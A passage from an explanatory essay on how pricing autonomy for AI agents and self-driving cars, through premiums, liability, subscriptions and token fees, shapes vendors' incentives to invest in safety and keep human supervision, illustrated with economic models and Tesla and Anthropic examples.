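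A penalty for bad resolutions would change this. If the vendor earned $1 for each correct resolution and paid the shop $4 for each wrong one, closing a query would be profitable on average only when the agent had more than an 80% chance of being right. With a $1 penalty, the threshold falls to 50%. A vendor that expects to lose customers over bad answers already faces something like a penalty, but it is delayed and hard to trace to any one query. The definition of "resolved" also matters, because if it includes every customer who gave up and stopped writing, the vendor can earn fees for failing to help them.

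### How much of this is really a price for autonomy

At least one customer service vendor charges directly for autonomy, but coding agents are sold differently. Anthropic restricted auto mode by plan for a couple of months, then offered it to everyone and made it the default, and the more expensive plans sell more usage and longer runs. BCG cites a survey in which 68% of software vendors charged separately for AI features or kept them for premium tiers. But "AI features" includes things like email summaries, so the figure is weak evidence of how many vendors charge for less supervision.

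Vendors have an obvious commercial reason to give autonomy away. BCG points out that when a vendor's prices follow its computing costs, revenue falls as models get cheaper unless usage grows very fast. Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, so a customer who moves a task from Sonnet to Haiku has to use twenty times as many tokens before Anthropic earns the same from it. A person who approves every command is unlikely to use that many. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). The keenest developers may have adopted it first, which could explain some of the gap, but finishing more work generally uses more tokens.

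Anthropic changed the default first on flat subscriptions, where longer runs earn it nothing extra until the subscriber reaches a limit. It also stopped charging for the classifier on those plans first. This order doesn't fit very well with usage revenue as the main motive, because Anthropic would then have started with the customers who pay for every token. Anthropic said it made the change for safety, because in its tests the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It could easily have had both motives, since subscribers who keep reaching their limits tend to buy bigger plans.

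Buyers may also limit what vendors can charge for autonomy. In BCG's survey, 91% of IT buyers were interested only in partially autonomous agents. If that is even roughly right, few companies would pay extra for an agent that never consults anyone, and vendors would do better to include that setting for free and charge for the work the agent does. Customers on metered Enterprise contracts would then still pay a real premium for autonomy, but through token charges.

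## Three views of what the premium does to safety

People disagree about whether an autonomy premium makes a vendor more careful. On the early-release view, the premium rewards vendors for releasing autonomy early and removing supervision, since that is what they are selling. On the reliability view, the premium rewards safety, because people who pay for autonomy insist on reliability. On the liability view, the premium matters much less than who bears the harm and whether buyers can see the risk.

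Most of the writers who made these arguments weren't thinking about AI subscriptions. The economics of product safety dates to the 1970s, and its examples include chainsaws and painkillers.

### The early-release view

The argument has three premises:

1. People who buy autonomy are paying largely to stop watching.
2. If nothing else about the system changes, risk rises as people watch less.
3. The vendor collects revenue as soon as it releases the feature, while much of the harm comes later and falls on other people.

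If all three are true, a vendor has a reason to release autonomy before anyone knows whether it is safe and to remove any supervision its customers find tiresome.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of the second premise in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They collected statements about what AI agents are for and what might go wrong with them, sorted these under fourteen values such as privacy and efficiency, and asked what happens to each value as a system takes over more control from people. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy all grow, as do some benefits, including how much help the agent gives.

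A buyer notices those benefits on the first day but may not notice most of the risks for months, so it is easier to charge for autonomy than for avoiding its dangers.

Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons why safety suffers. Steps that look harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful. An agent that operates a computer the way a person does can delete files or spend money without setting off any warning. People also place too much trust in a system that is usually right, so they may stop checking it at about the point where the product becomes good enough to sell.

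In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. On the early-release view, a vendor that charges for autonomy earns money by removing the people who do this sort of checking.

This argument explains how autonomy could raise risk but doesn't measure by how much. Mitchell and colleagues object only to full autonomy, and think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance. Their scale also fits permission modes awkwardly, because its top level is an agent that writes and runs new code, which a coding agent does even when a person approves every command. Their subject is risk, so others have to defend the inference from risk to revenue.

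For cars, the best support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". New York's subscription law, however, treats partial automation differently from those features.

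If Harkey is right, drivers who pay for these systems are buying comfort. A carmaker that sells comfort has a reason to keep safeguards lenient, because repeated reminders to watch the road make driving less relaxing. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Harkey warned that partial automation can create new risks when safeguards are poor, and the institute found that most of the systems it tested had safeguards that were not robust enough. IIHS's *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do* describes a letter in which six senators complained that people use these systems on roads the systems were not designed for, and that the technology can make drivers complacent.

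IIHS objects to weak safeguards and to people mistaking a convenience for a safety feature, but not to carmakers charging for the convenience. Its findings therefore support the first two premises and have little bearing on the third.

The third premise was strongest when Tesla sold Full Self-Driving outright, and it is somewhat weaker now that subscribers can leave after bad news. The argument also assumes that the vendor controls the release date, but sometimes a regulator does. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), member states may vote as early as 15 December on EU approval of Tesla's supervised system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla cannot skip that vote, but the revenue it expects gives it a reason to lobby for a quick one.

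### The reliability view

The reliability view starts from what a mistake costs the buyer. In *The Economics of Product Safety*, Oi (1973) argued that demand for a risky product depends on its full price, which is the purchase price plus the damage the buyer can expect to suffer. A sensible buyer picks the version with the lowest full price, even if another version has a lower purchase price.

Suppose one coding agent costs $100 a month and has a one-in-fifty chance each month of making a mistake that costs the buyer $5,000. The expected damage is $100 a month, so the full price is $200. Suppose a rival costs $150 a month but has only a one-in-five-hundred chance of such a mistake, so its full price is $160. A buyer who knows these figures will choose the rival, and its vendor will earn $50 a month more for selling the safer product.

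Oi argued that making sellers pay for accidents could, under fairly plausible conditions, increase the production of riskier versions of a product. He was responding to people who favored seller liability because they believed it would drive the most hazardous products off the market, and he argued that economic theory didn't support that belief.

Autonomy adds to Oi's argument because supervision and reliability are partly substitutes. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes a month, each costing $200 if nobody catches it. A buyer who reviews the work and catches eight of them loses $400, so halving the number of mistakes saves that buyer $200. A buyer who has stopped reviewing loses $2,000, so the same improvement saves $1,000, five times as much. On this reasoning, customers who want autonomy will pay the most for safety, and a vendor can't charge them much until its system is dependable.

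*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) contains the best evidence that buyers respond to danger. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. It recovered to 24% after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave out coupons for free Tylenol. Odwalla lost 90% of its juice sales after an *E. coli* outbreak. Buyers also reward safety. Volvo has been able to charge more because of its cars' reputation for safety, and Cirrus became the leading maker of four-seat, single-engine planes largely by fitting a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground.

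In one of their examples, Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, but a government study later blamed the drivers. Buyers punished Audi, possibly for a fault its cars never had. A vendor with customers like these has a strong incentive to look safe, which only partly overlaps with the incentive to be safe.

Polinsky and Shavell think market pressure works best on large companies with widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch them closely and the companies have more sales to lose. Tesla and the big AI companies fit that description. They add that the pressure weakens when harm is small, rare, slow to appear, hidden or hard to trace to a product. Many software faults cause harm of this kind. If an agent introduces a security hole in March and a thief uses it the following January, the customer may never connect the two.

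Studies of several widely sold products, including small aircraft, found that product liability did not measurably improve safety, and legal costs exceeded the compensation that reached victims. So a defender of the reliability view can argue that pressure from paying customers may do more for safety than lawsuits do, at least for popular products.

Some vendors already tie their income to what their systems can do. The clearest example is the customer-service company that charges only for resolved queries, and Elon Musk has said that Tesla's price will rise as its system becomes more capable. Capability is related to how seldom a system causes harm, but a support agent can resolve more queries by being bolder, as the missing-parcel example showed.

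IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reports a survey of more than 1,000 drivers, who preferred systems with appropriate safeguards. Alexandra Mueller, who designed the survey, said that carmakers often assume people want as much technology as they can get. But it is easier to approve of safeguards in a survey than to put up with them on a long drive.

The oldest objection is about what buyers know. Goldberg (1974), in *The Economics of Product Safety and Imperfect Information*, pointed out that safety is a problem only when buyers are poorly informed, so a model that assumes well-informed buyers is a doubtful guide to policy. Oi (1974), in *The Economics of Product Safety*, replied that the right goal is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, and that Goldberg had largely ignored that goal. Oi's point about the goal is fair, but it doesn't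 show that buyers know enough to reach it. The buyer in the example above could choose the safer agent only because somebody had supplied the accident rates.

### The liability view

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates most of the liability view with a small example in which an accident causes a loss of 100 and the party that might cause it chooses how much care to take.

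| Care taken | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society. A company that never pays for accidents bears only the cost of care, so it takes none. A company under strict liability must pay for every accident it causes, whether or not it was at fault, so it faces the totals in the last column and chooses moderate care. A premium that doesn't depend on the company's care adds the same amount to every row, so it doesn't change the choice.

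The reliability view is right that pressure from customers can partly replace the courts here, but Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that this works only when the customers are the ones who get hurt. A pizza parlour loses business if its food poisons people, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next. A pedestrian in front of a car that is steering itself is in the same position as the people harmed by that spill, and so is someone whose medical records leak because another company's coding agent made a mistake.

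Shavell helped write the main works behind both the reliability view and the liability view. The two views share nearly all their theory but differ on the facts, mainly how much buyers know and how many victims are customers.

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) analyzes how buyers' knowledge of risk affects the care companies take. If buyers can see how risky each company's product is, companies take the right amount of care even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk, then without liability no company takes any care, because it can't charge more for precautions its customers can't see. If buyers also underestimate the average risk, they buy too much of the product, and strict liability is needed to correct both the lack of care and the excess purchases.

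Shavell notes that people who underestimate a danger won't want a full warranty, because it raises the price and seems to offer them little. This might help explain why vendors so often sell capability and free time but leave the risk with the customer.

Some companies do accept liability by contract. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) models a company whose customers differ in how often they have accidents. In the model, the company accepts liability and invests efficiently in safety when the most accident-prone customers benefit least from the product, net of the harm they expect. So a vendor's willingness to accept liability may depend on its customers as well as its confidence in its system.

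*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, argues that relying on informed buyers to keep products safe works poorly for AI. Airline passengers can't inspect the software that flies the plane, and AI systems are even harder to assess because their own developers struggle to explain why a neural network does what it does. Buyers can learn from failures, but only after someone has been harmed. A company may also misjudge its own system and so spend too little on safety, even if it fully intends to satisfy its customers.

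Competition can make this worse. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can gain by cutting safety work to finish sooner, and its rivals then have a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues note that this isn't common among drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They admit that being first in AI may not bring a great advantage. They also assume companies care only about profit, which they don't believe, to see how bad things could get.

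The race argument partly supports the early-release view, because an autonomy premium makes being first more valuable and so can speed up a race. A defender of the liability view can still say that a high price does much less damage when the vendor expects to pay for the harm, but can't really say that price never matters.

Price also matters under the negligence rule, where a company pays for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care. In one of Shavell's examples, increasing an activity from two units to three brings the company a benefit of 9, costs it 3 in extra care and causes expected accident losses of 10. Society is worse off by 4, but the company goes ahead because it has been careful, so it doesn't pay the 10 and gains 6. Similarly, a vendor with usage-based pricing might take reasonable care over every run of its agent and still have a reason to sell more unattended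 runs than it would if it paid for all the remaining accidents.

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2020) considers a future in which all vehicles are autonomous. He finds that ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave accident risks where they would be with no liability, and that having damages paid to the state would be better. In his earlier book, he gives a general reason why such payments can help. Both sides will limit a risky activity only if both bear the loss from accidents, which can't happen if one side compensates the other.

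### Where they disagree

The three views make different predictions about each of the disputed questions.

| Question | Early-release view | Reliability view | Liability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the premium speed up release? | Yes, because revenue starts at release | No, vendors wait until buyers trust the system | Only where the vendor escapes most of the harm |
| Where do losses fall? | On buyers and strangers, after the vendor has its money | Back on the vendor, through lost sales | Wherever law and contracts put them |
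| Does supervision drop? | Yes, because buyers paid to stop watching | Only as far as reliability justifies | Yes, where people misjudge the risk or someone else bears it |
| Does safety spending follow revenue? | No, the money goes on removing interruptions | Yes, because safety is what earns the revenue | No, it follows the harm the vendor expects to pay for |

Each view is also hard to reconcile with some of what vendors have done. If revenue pushes vendors to remove supervision, it is odd that Anthropic, after making auto mode the default for some scripted runs, reversed the change less than three weeks later. Carmakers have also withdrawn their eyes-off systems, and Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own, for fear that one might drain a customer's bank account. Defenders of the early-release view could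 answer that these vendors feared lawsuits or angry customers, but they would then be conceding a good deal to the other two views.

Tesla's prices are hard to reconcile with the reliability view because they fell while Tesla kept releasing new versions. It is even harder to explain why so many Claude Code sessions started in the loosest permission mode when many of those users could have chosen a mode with an automated check. People who wanted autonomy and cared about reliability should have preferred the check, unless they thought the risk was tiny or didn't think about it.

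The liability view doesn't easily explain why vendors do safety work voluntarily. In Shavell's simplest case, a company that doesn't pay for accidents takes no care. Anthropic's customers bear most of the risk from its coding agent, yet Anthropic built the classifier and later stopped charging subscribers for it. A defender can reply that Anthropic was protecting its reputation, which the theory allows for when buyers can see the risk. But if reputation can explain any safety spending that liability doesn't, the view rules out very little.

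A better test would be a vendor that changed how it charged while the law and its customers' knowledge stayed about the same. Tesla came close in early 2026, when it moved new customers to subscriptions but kept drivers just as responsible for the car. If the change made Tesla noticeably more or less careful, that would be hard to explain under the liability view.

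## How price, liability and supervision set a vendor's incentives

The three views share enough theory that one small model can represent them all. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers. In it, a vendor's spending on safety depends on how much of the harm the vendor bears, and the size of the premium affects only some decisions.

### The share of harm a vendor counts

Suppose a vendor sells an autonomy tier to a fixed number of buyers and spends *s* on safety, in millions of dollars. The system's total expected harm is *H*(*s*), which falls as *s* rises. Three more numbers determine who bears that harm and who takes notice of it:

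- *L* is the vendor's liability share, the fraction of the harm that it ends up paying for.
- *t* is the part of the remaining harm that falls on outsiders, such as pedestrians.
- *f* is the fraction of their own risk that buyers foresee and deduct from what they will pay.

The vendor pays *L* × *H* directly, which leaves (1 − *L*)*H* for everyone else. Buyers bear (1 − *L*)(1 − *t*)*H* of this, and they pay less for the tier by a fraction *f* of that amount. Outsiders aren't customers, so they have no price to bargain over. If buyers would pay *V* in total for a version that never caused harm, then

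profit = *V* − *f*(1 − *L*)(1 − *t*)*H*(*s*) − *L* × *H*(*s*) − *s*.

Collecting the two harm terms gives

profit = *V* − *kH*(*s*) − *s*, where *k* = *L* + *f*(1 − *L*)(1 − *t*).

Avoiding a dollar of harm is therefore worth *k* dollars to the vendor. The vendor spends the socially best amount to prevent harm if *k* is 1, and nothing if *k* is 0.

The autonomy premium is part of *V*, which doesn't depend on *s*. The vendor keeps spending on safety until another dollar would reduce *kH* by only a dollar, and that point is the same whether the premium is $10 a month or $1,000. The premium only has to be large enough to make the tier worth selling.

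Let *H*(*s*) = 10,000/*s*. Society does best by minimising *s* + 10,000/*s*, which means spending $100 million and accepting $100 million of harm. The vendor minimises *s* + 10,000*k*/*s* instead, so it spends 100 × √*k*. With *L* = 0.1, *f* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5,

*k* = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.235.

The vendor spends about $48 million on safety. This saves it $52 million but causes an extra $106 million of harm, bringing the total harm to about $206 million.

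| Case | *L* | *f* | *t* | *k* | Safety spending ($m) | Harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.235 | 48 | 206 |
| Buyers foresee none of their risk | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 32 | 316 |
| Buyers foresee all of their risk | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 74 | 135 |
| Buyers foresee everything and no outsider gets hurt | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Vendor pays for 60% of the harm | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 81 | 123 |

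The reliability view is right in the fourth case. Liability makes no difference there because buyers already make the vendor bear all the harm it doesn't pay for in court. In the second case, *k* equals *L*, so only liability matters. When half of the remaining harm falls on strangers, even perfectly informed buyers raise *k* only about halfway to 1.

The fraction *f* has to measure whether buyers notice a change in this vendor's safety. It is effectively zero for buyers who know only the average risk of such products, as in Shavell's analysis, and it can exceed 1, as it probably did for Audi.

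Vendors can partly choose *L* through their contracts. In Hua and Spier's model, a company that disclaims liability also spends too little on safety. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a user, an agent provider and the platform on which the agent acts. It finds that the provider captures only part of the social value of reducing risk, so *k* is again below 1.

### When to release

Suppose the vendor can either release the tier today or test it for another month. A million drivers would each pay $99 to use it during that month, before any deduction for risk, so waiting gives up $99 million of value. Assume the vendor captures all of it. The extra month of testing would avoid $150 million of harm.

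Waiting would leave society $51 million better off, because it would avoid $150 million of harm at a cost of $99 million. The vendor counts only 0.235 × $150 million, or about $35 million, of the avoided harm. That is much less than the cost of waiting, so the vendor releases without waiting.

The premium did not affect the spending decision, but it does determine whether the vendor waits to release. At $30 a month, waiting would cost the vendor $30 million, so it would wait. In this example the vendor releases early whenever the month is worth more than $35 million, but early release is good for society only if the month is worth more than $150 million.

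Better-informed buyers alone would not persuade the vendor to wait. Even if buyers foresaw all of their own risk, the vendor would count $82.5 million of the avoided harm, which is still less than $99 million. With the original buyers, the vendor would wait only if its liability share exceeded 60%.

This is the early-release view's best case, but it relies on the harm being unavoidable once the product is out, and software vendors can often repair a fault later. *Sell First, Fix Later* models that choice and finds that a larger market gives vendors more reason to release a buggy product early and patch it, because a patch costs about the same to write for ten thousand customers as for ten million. In the same model, a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, so being able to patch doesn't always lead vendors to release too soon.

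### When supervision falls

So far the amount of supervision has been fixed, but an autonomy tier usually reduces it. Suppose that in the base case buyers watch closely enough to catch half of the system's harmful mistakes. If they stop watching, the harm at any level of safety spending doubles, to 20,000/*s*.

The vendor responds by raising its safety spending from $48 million to $69 million, because each fault now costs its customers more and they deduct some of that from the price they will pay. Harm still rises from $206 million to $292 million, because the extra spending replaces only part of the supervision that people have stopped providing. These results support the reliability view's claim that removing supervision makes safety more valuable to the vendor, and the early-release view's claim that the public ends up less safe.

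The premium affects whether the vendor sells the hands-off tier at all. Selling it raises the vendor's costs, including safety spending and the harm it counts, from about $97 million to $137 million, so the vendor profits if the tier brings in more than $40 million in extra revenue. The cost to everyone, counting all the harm, rises by roughly $105 million, from about $255 million to $360 million. If buyers value the time the tier frees up at $70 million and pay that much for it, the vendor will sell the tier even though it adds more to society's costs than buyers gain.

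In practice buyers also choose how much to watch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for this choice. If an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, the average cost per action is

*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *ba*),

where *c* is the cost of reviewing an action and *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one. The term with *b* is there because unreviewed errors feed into later actions that nobody reviews either, so harm grows faster than autonomy does.

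When the harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, reviewing about a fifth of actions is cheapest. When the harm is 80% of the review cost, it is best to review 92% of them. When the harm exceeds the review cost, the agent should have no autonomy. The formula behind these figures is a conceptual sketch that nobody has fitted to data, but it shows how quickly the right amount of supervision can change with the stakes.

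Those answers suit a buyer who counts all of the harm. Buyers in the base case count only 13.5% of it (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5), because they overlook most of their own risk and don't bear the rest. To them, mistakes by the agent that needs 92% of its actions reviewed seem to cost only about 11% as much as a review, so under the formula they review nothing. The gaps that make the vendor spend too little on safety can therefore also make its customers supervise too little.

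*Delegation and Oversight* (2026) models autonomy tiers much as vendors sell them. A provider offers products with different autonomy ceilings. Each user picks one, then decides how much of the remaining work to hand over, up to that product's ceiling. The provider can't observe how much each user gains from delegating, so it must design the range without knowing who will choose which product. The small model above simplifies this by treating buyers as identical.

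People who don't use the product may also change how careful they are. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) simulates a road shared by automated cars and ordinary drivers. A lawmaker first sets how strictly to judge each side after a crash. A manufacturer then chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and human drivers decide how carefully to drive when they meet one. Each driver weighs the effort of being careful against their expected share of the crash losses.

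As automated cars grow to about 70% of traffic, the manufacturer makes them more careful, and human drivers become less careful around them. Human drivers also take less care around automated cars than around other human drivers. Above 70%, the manufacturer spends slightly less on sensors, and human drivers become a little more careful again.

Total crashes still fall as automated cars spread, so the drivers' carelessness cancels only part of the benefit. But if the manufacturer puts far more weight on the cost of sensors than on crash losses, its cars drive much less carefully than people do. Drivers compensate by being more careful, but crashes still increase until automated cars make up about 40% of traffic.

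Di and colleagues got these results from a simulation, and they chose its parameters partly so that the game would have a single solution. They left out Level 2 and Level 3 cars, because modelling those would require a better understanding of how people interact with automation, and they didn't model the decision to buy a car. The careless drivers in their simulation are in other vehicles. Someone supervising from the driver's seat may behave quite differently, so we need evidence about supervisors to know how far their attention falls.

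### When safety brings in more buyers

The premium did not affect the spending decision because the number of buyers was fixed. It does affect the decision if a safer product attracts more buyers. Suppose an improvement brings in 10,000 extra subscribers. They would pay about $12 million a year at $99 a month and about $36 million at $299, so a vendor charging the higher price would gain three times as much revenue from the improvement.

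*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) includes this effect in a model of driverless cars. A single company invests in a stock of safety knowledge, which loses 7% of its value each year, and chooses when to launch and what price to charge. It pays a fixed share of the damage from every crash, which corresponds to *L*. Owners bear the rest but don't count all of it, for example because they have insurance or couldn't afford to pay a large claim. With the paper's numbers for the American car market, an owner counts about 56% of the estimated $39,200 cost of an average crash.

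In the model, safety raises a company's profit by reducing the liability cost of each car sold and by attracting more buyers. Each additional sale earns the company its profit margin, so a higher margin gives it more reason to invest in safety. Even a company with no liability invests a good deal in safety, although less than would be best for society.

Raising the company's liability share delays the launch of its cars and makes them safer in the long run. With no liability, the company launches when its cars have about 12 crashes per 100 cars a year, compared with 7.4 for ordinary cars. With a 29% share, it waits about seven years, and the paper's formulas imply a rate of about 9 at launch.

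But for the first eight years the company with no liability has the safest technology, and the company with the 29% share takes about twenty years to overtake it. This is because liability raises the price and slows sales, so at first there are fewer cars over which to recover the cost of an improvement. This delay doesn't appear in the model with a fixed number of buyers, where a higher *L* increases safety spending immediately, as long as buyers deduct less than the full harm that the vendor doesn't pay for.

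Above 29%, the company never launches. That threshold depends on the cost of safety investment, which Dawid and Muehlheusser did not measure. They chose a cost at which some such threshold would exist, so the figure is not an estimate of how much liability carmakers can bear. The direction of the effect is more believable than the number.

The paper also considers a negligence rule, under which the company pays for crashes only while its cars fail to meet a set standard. The company invests faster early on because meeting the standard ends its liability. The best standard in the model allows about 8.5 crashes per 100 cars a year, which is more than ordinary cars have. It is still the best because the first buyers value a driverless car enough to outweigh the additional crashes, and early investment makes later cars safer.

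The company in the model has no rivals, so it never has to rush to market. Nobody supervises its cars. Each car's crash rate is fixed at the time of sale, so the model excludes the software updates that Tesla and other vendors rely on and is little help in comparing an upfront sale with a subscription.

### Upfront sales and subscriptions

After an upfront sale, the vendor already has the buyer's money, so a buyer who later learns that the product is dangerous can't pay less for it. The *f* term in *k* therefore disappears for existing customers, and the vendor counts only its liability share.

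Suppose that a year after release the vendor finds a fault. Repairing it would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million of harm. A vendor that has sold the product outright, with *L* = 0.1, and expects no new customers would gain $10 million from the repair before costs, so it doesn't make it. A vendor with subscribers would gain $23.5 million before costs, because subscribers would otherwise pay less or leave, so it makes the repair.

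This assumes that subscribers can leave easily. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a vendor and an organisation that adopts its AI system, and divides the organisation's recourse by one plus its switching cost, so a switching cost of 1 halves the recourse. If *f* in the example also halved, from 0.3 to 0.15, the repair would be worth about $17 million to the vendor, which would again leave the fault in place. Cybercab owners would seem to be in a weak position, since the car won't move without its subscription.

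A vendor that sells outright may have other reasons to fix the fault. It might want new customers, who will hear about accidents involving existing ones, or the law might force it to pay for the repair. Buyers who expect the vendor to neglect repairs could also refuse to pay much at the start. The case for subscriptions is strongest when the vendor has already sold to most of the people who will ever buy.

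Research on ordinary software mostly supports the case for subscriptions. Choudhary (2007), in *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service*, finds that in most conditions a publisher invests more in product development under a subscription than under a one-time licence, which leads to better software. Better software isn't necessarily safer, though, because the publisher could spend the money on new features. *Patching the Cloud* starts from a different advantage, which is that a vendor that runs the software for its customers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. This has the same effect as a higher *L* but doesn't require a court.

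A subscription may also make the vendor less willing to delay a release. If the release is a month late, a customer who would have bought the product outright for $8,000 will probably still buy it, so the vendor loses only some interest. A subscriber who pays $99 a month won't pay double the next month, so the vendor loses that $99 for good if the car will be retired on the same date either way. A subscription can therefore give a vendor more reason both to repair its product after release and to release it before it's ready.

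### Charging by the token or by a flat fee

The choice between per-token pricing and a flat fee raises a different problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms can add more safety training before they compete for customers. Accident costs fall as safety training increases, and in the simplest case they are inversely proportional to it.

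In this model, only the firms bear the costs of accidents. The provider has no liability and no reputation to protect, so it invests in safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI.

Even though the firms know their risks perfectly, the provider has too little reason to invest because it has to share the gains with them. If it has half the bargaining power, it keeps at most half of what its safety work is worth to the firms. The firms might be willing to pay for more safety work together, but each bargains separately and nobody collects their contributions. Tsoy concludes that the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

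Token fees further weaken a provider's incentive to invest in safety. A firm that pays by the token has a higher cost for each sale, so it sells less and loses market share to its rivals. Every extra dollar the provider collects in token fees therefore costs the firm more than a dollar. Under what Tsoy calls a subscription, the firm pays the provider's computing cost plus a fixed fee that doesn't affect how much the firm sells. The provider earns more from a safer model under a subscription than under token fees, so it invests more in safety.

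Token fees reduce the provider's gain from safety more when firms compete more fiercely. Tsoy's formulas imply that with two firms selling fairly different products (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the gain is about 6% smaller under token fees. With five firms selling near-substitutes (a similarity of 0.9), each extra dollar collected through tokens costs a firm about $1.53, and the provider's gain is about 34% smaller.

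If this carries over to real contracts, Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which charges for every token, rewards safety less than a fixed fee plus tokens sold at cost would. But many companies that buy coding agents don't compete with each other over how cheaply they write software, and for them the difference would be small.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite. It argues that flat-rate pricing "invites unpriced exposure" when there is no limit on how much an agent does, and proposes a charge for each use plus a liability premium that rises as the work gets harder to check. The two arguments concern different failures. Tsoy's firms pay for every accident and choose how much to use the model with that cost in mind. But if nobody pays for the accidents that an extra unattended run might cause, a flat fee makes the run look free. The liability premium would correct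 this, but an ordinary token price wouldn't, because tokens cost the same whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous.

Tsoy also finds that a provider's safety work may not make the final products any safer. Up to a point, the firms cut their own safety training by exactly as much as the provider's training replaces, so customers are better protected only if the provider goes beyond what the firms would have achieved by themselves. A company would be doing the same thing if it relaxed its own code review because its coding agent came with an automated check.

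But competition leads each firm to invest more in preventing accidents than would maximise the industry's profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. This gives some support to the reliability view, at least among companies that pay for their own accidents.

In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, which the provider raises to cover it. This agrees with the fourth row of the table, where buyers foresee everything and bear all the harm that the vendor doesn't. Adding new liability has a mixed effect because it makes accidents more expensive but also makes the technology less profitable, so the firms use less of it and gain less from making it safer.

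In an extension of the model, Tsoy counts uncompensated harm to consumers. Even then, more safety spending is not always better, because safer products sell more, and more sales mean more of the accidents that training can't prevent. The model doesn't include supervision or release dates, so it can't show whether a vendor would remove human checks or launch too soon.

### Harm too large to pay for

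Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more safety training. Dawid and Muehlheusser use the damage from an average car crash, and Di and colleagues also study individual crashes. In each case, somebody could plausibly pay for the harm. None of these models covers an accident whose damages would be many times what the vendor could pay.

The small model can represent such an accident, but with very different numbers. Suppose a company worth $50 billion sells an agent that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. The company can't pay more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $50 million, and *L* is at most 0.05 even if the law holds it responsible for all of the harm.

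Buyers' caution won't make up the difference, because nearly all of the harm would fall on other people. If *t* is 0.95 and *f* is still 0.3, then *k* is about 0.064. On the harm curve used earlier, the vendor would spend about $25 million where $100 million would be best. It would probably spend even less, because buyers have no experience of a disaster that has never happened, so *f* may be close to zero.

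A large premium helps slightly with this problem, because a richer company has more to lose. If revenue from autonomy doubled the company's value to $100 billion, *L* could reach 0.1. But the same revenue would make each month of delay more expensive. When deciding whether to release, the company would weigh that certain loss against the risk of a disaster, and it could pay at most a tenth of the disaster's cost.

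## Does the premium bring autonomy to market sooner?

In the timing model, a vendor releases early when it values a month of revenue more than preventing the harm that another month of testing would avoid. This assumes that the vendor has to release the product before anyone pays for it. But Tesla charged for self-driving capability years before any customer's car could drive itself, so claims about early selling and early deployment need separate evidence.

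### Ten years of selling in advance

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving, and let buyers order a "Full Self-Driving Capability" package. Korosec (2016), in *4 Reasons Why Tesla’s Autonomous Driving Announcement Matters*, gave the price as $8,000. She noted that Tesla still had to validate the software and get regulators' approval, so it was unclear when customers could use it. Tesla also warned buyers on its order page, which The Drive quotes, that the feature was "dependent upon extensive software validation and regulatory approval", and gave no delivery date.

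Two years later, Tesla still had not delivered it and removed the option from its online order pages. The self-driving part of the package had cost between $3,000 and $5,000 by then, according to Electrek (2018). Tesla later put the option back on sale.

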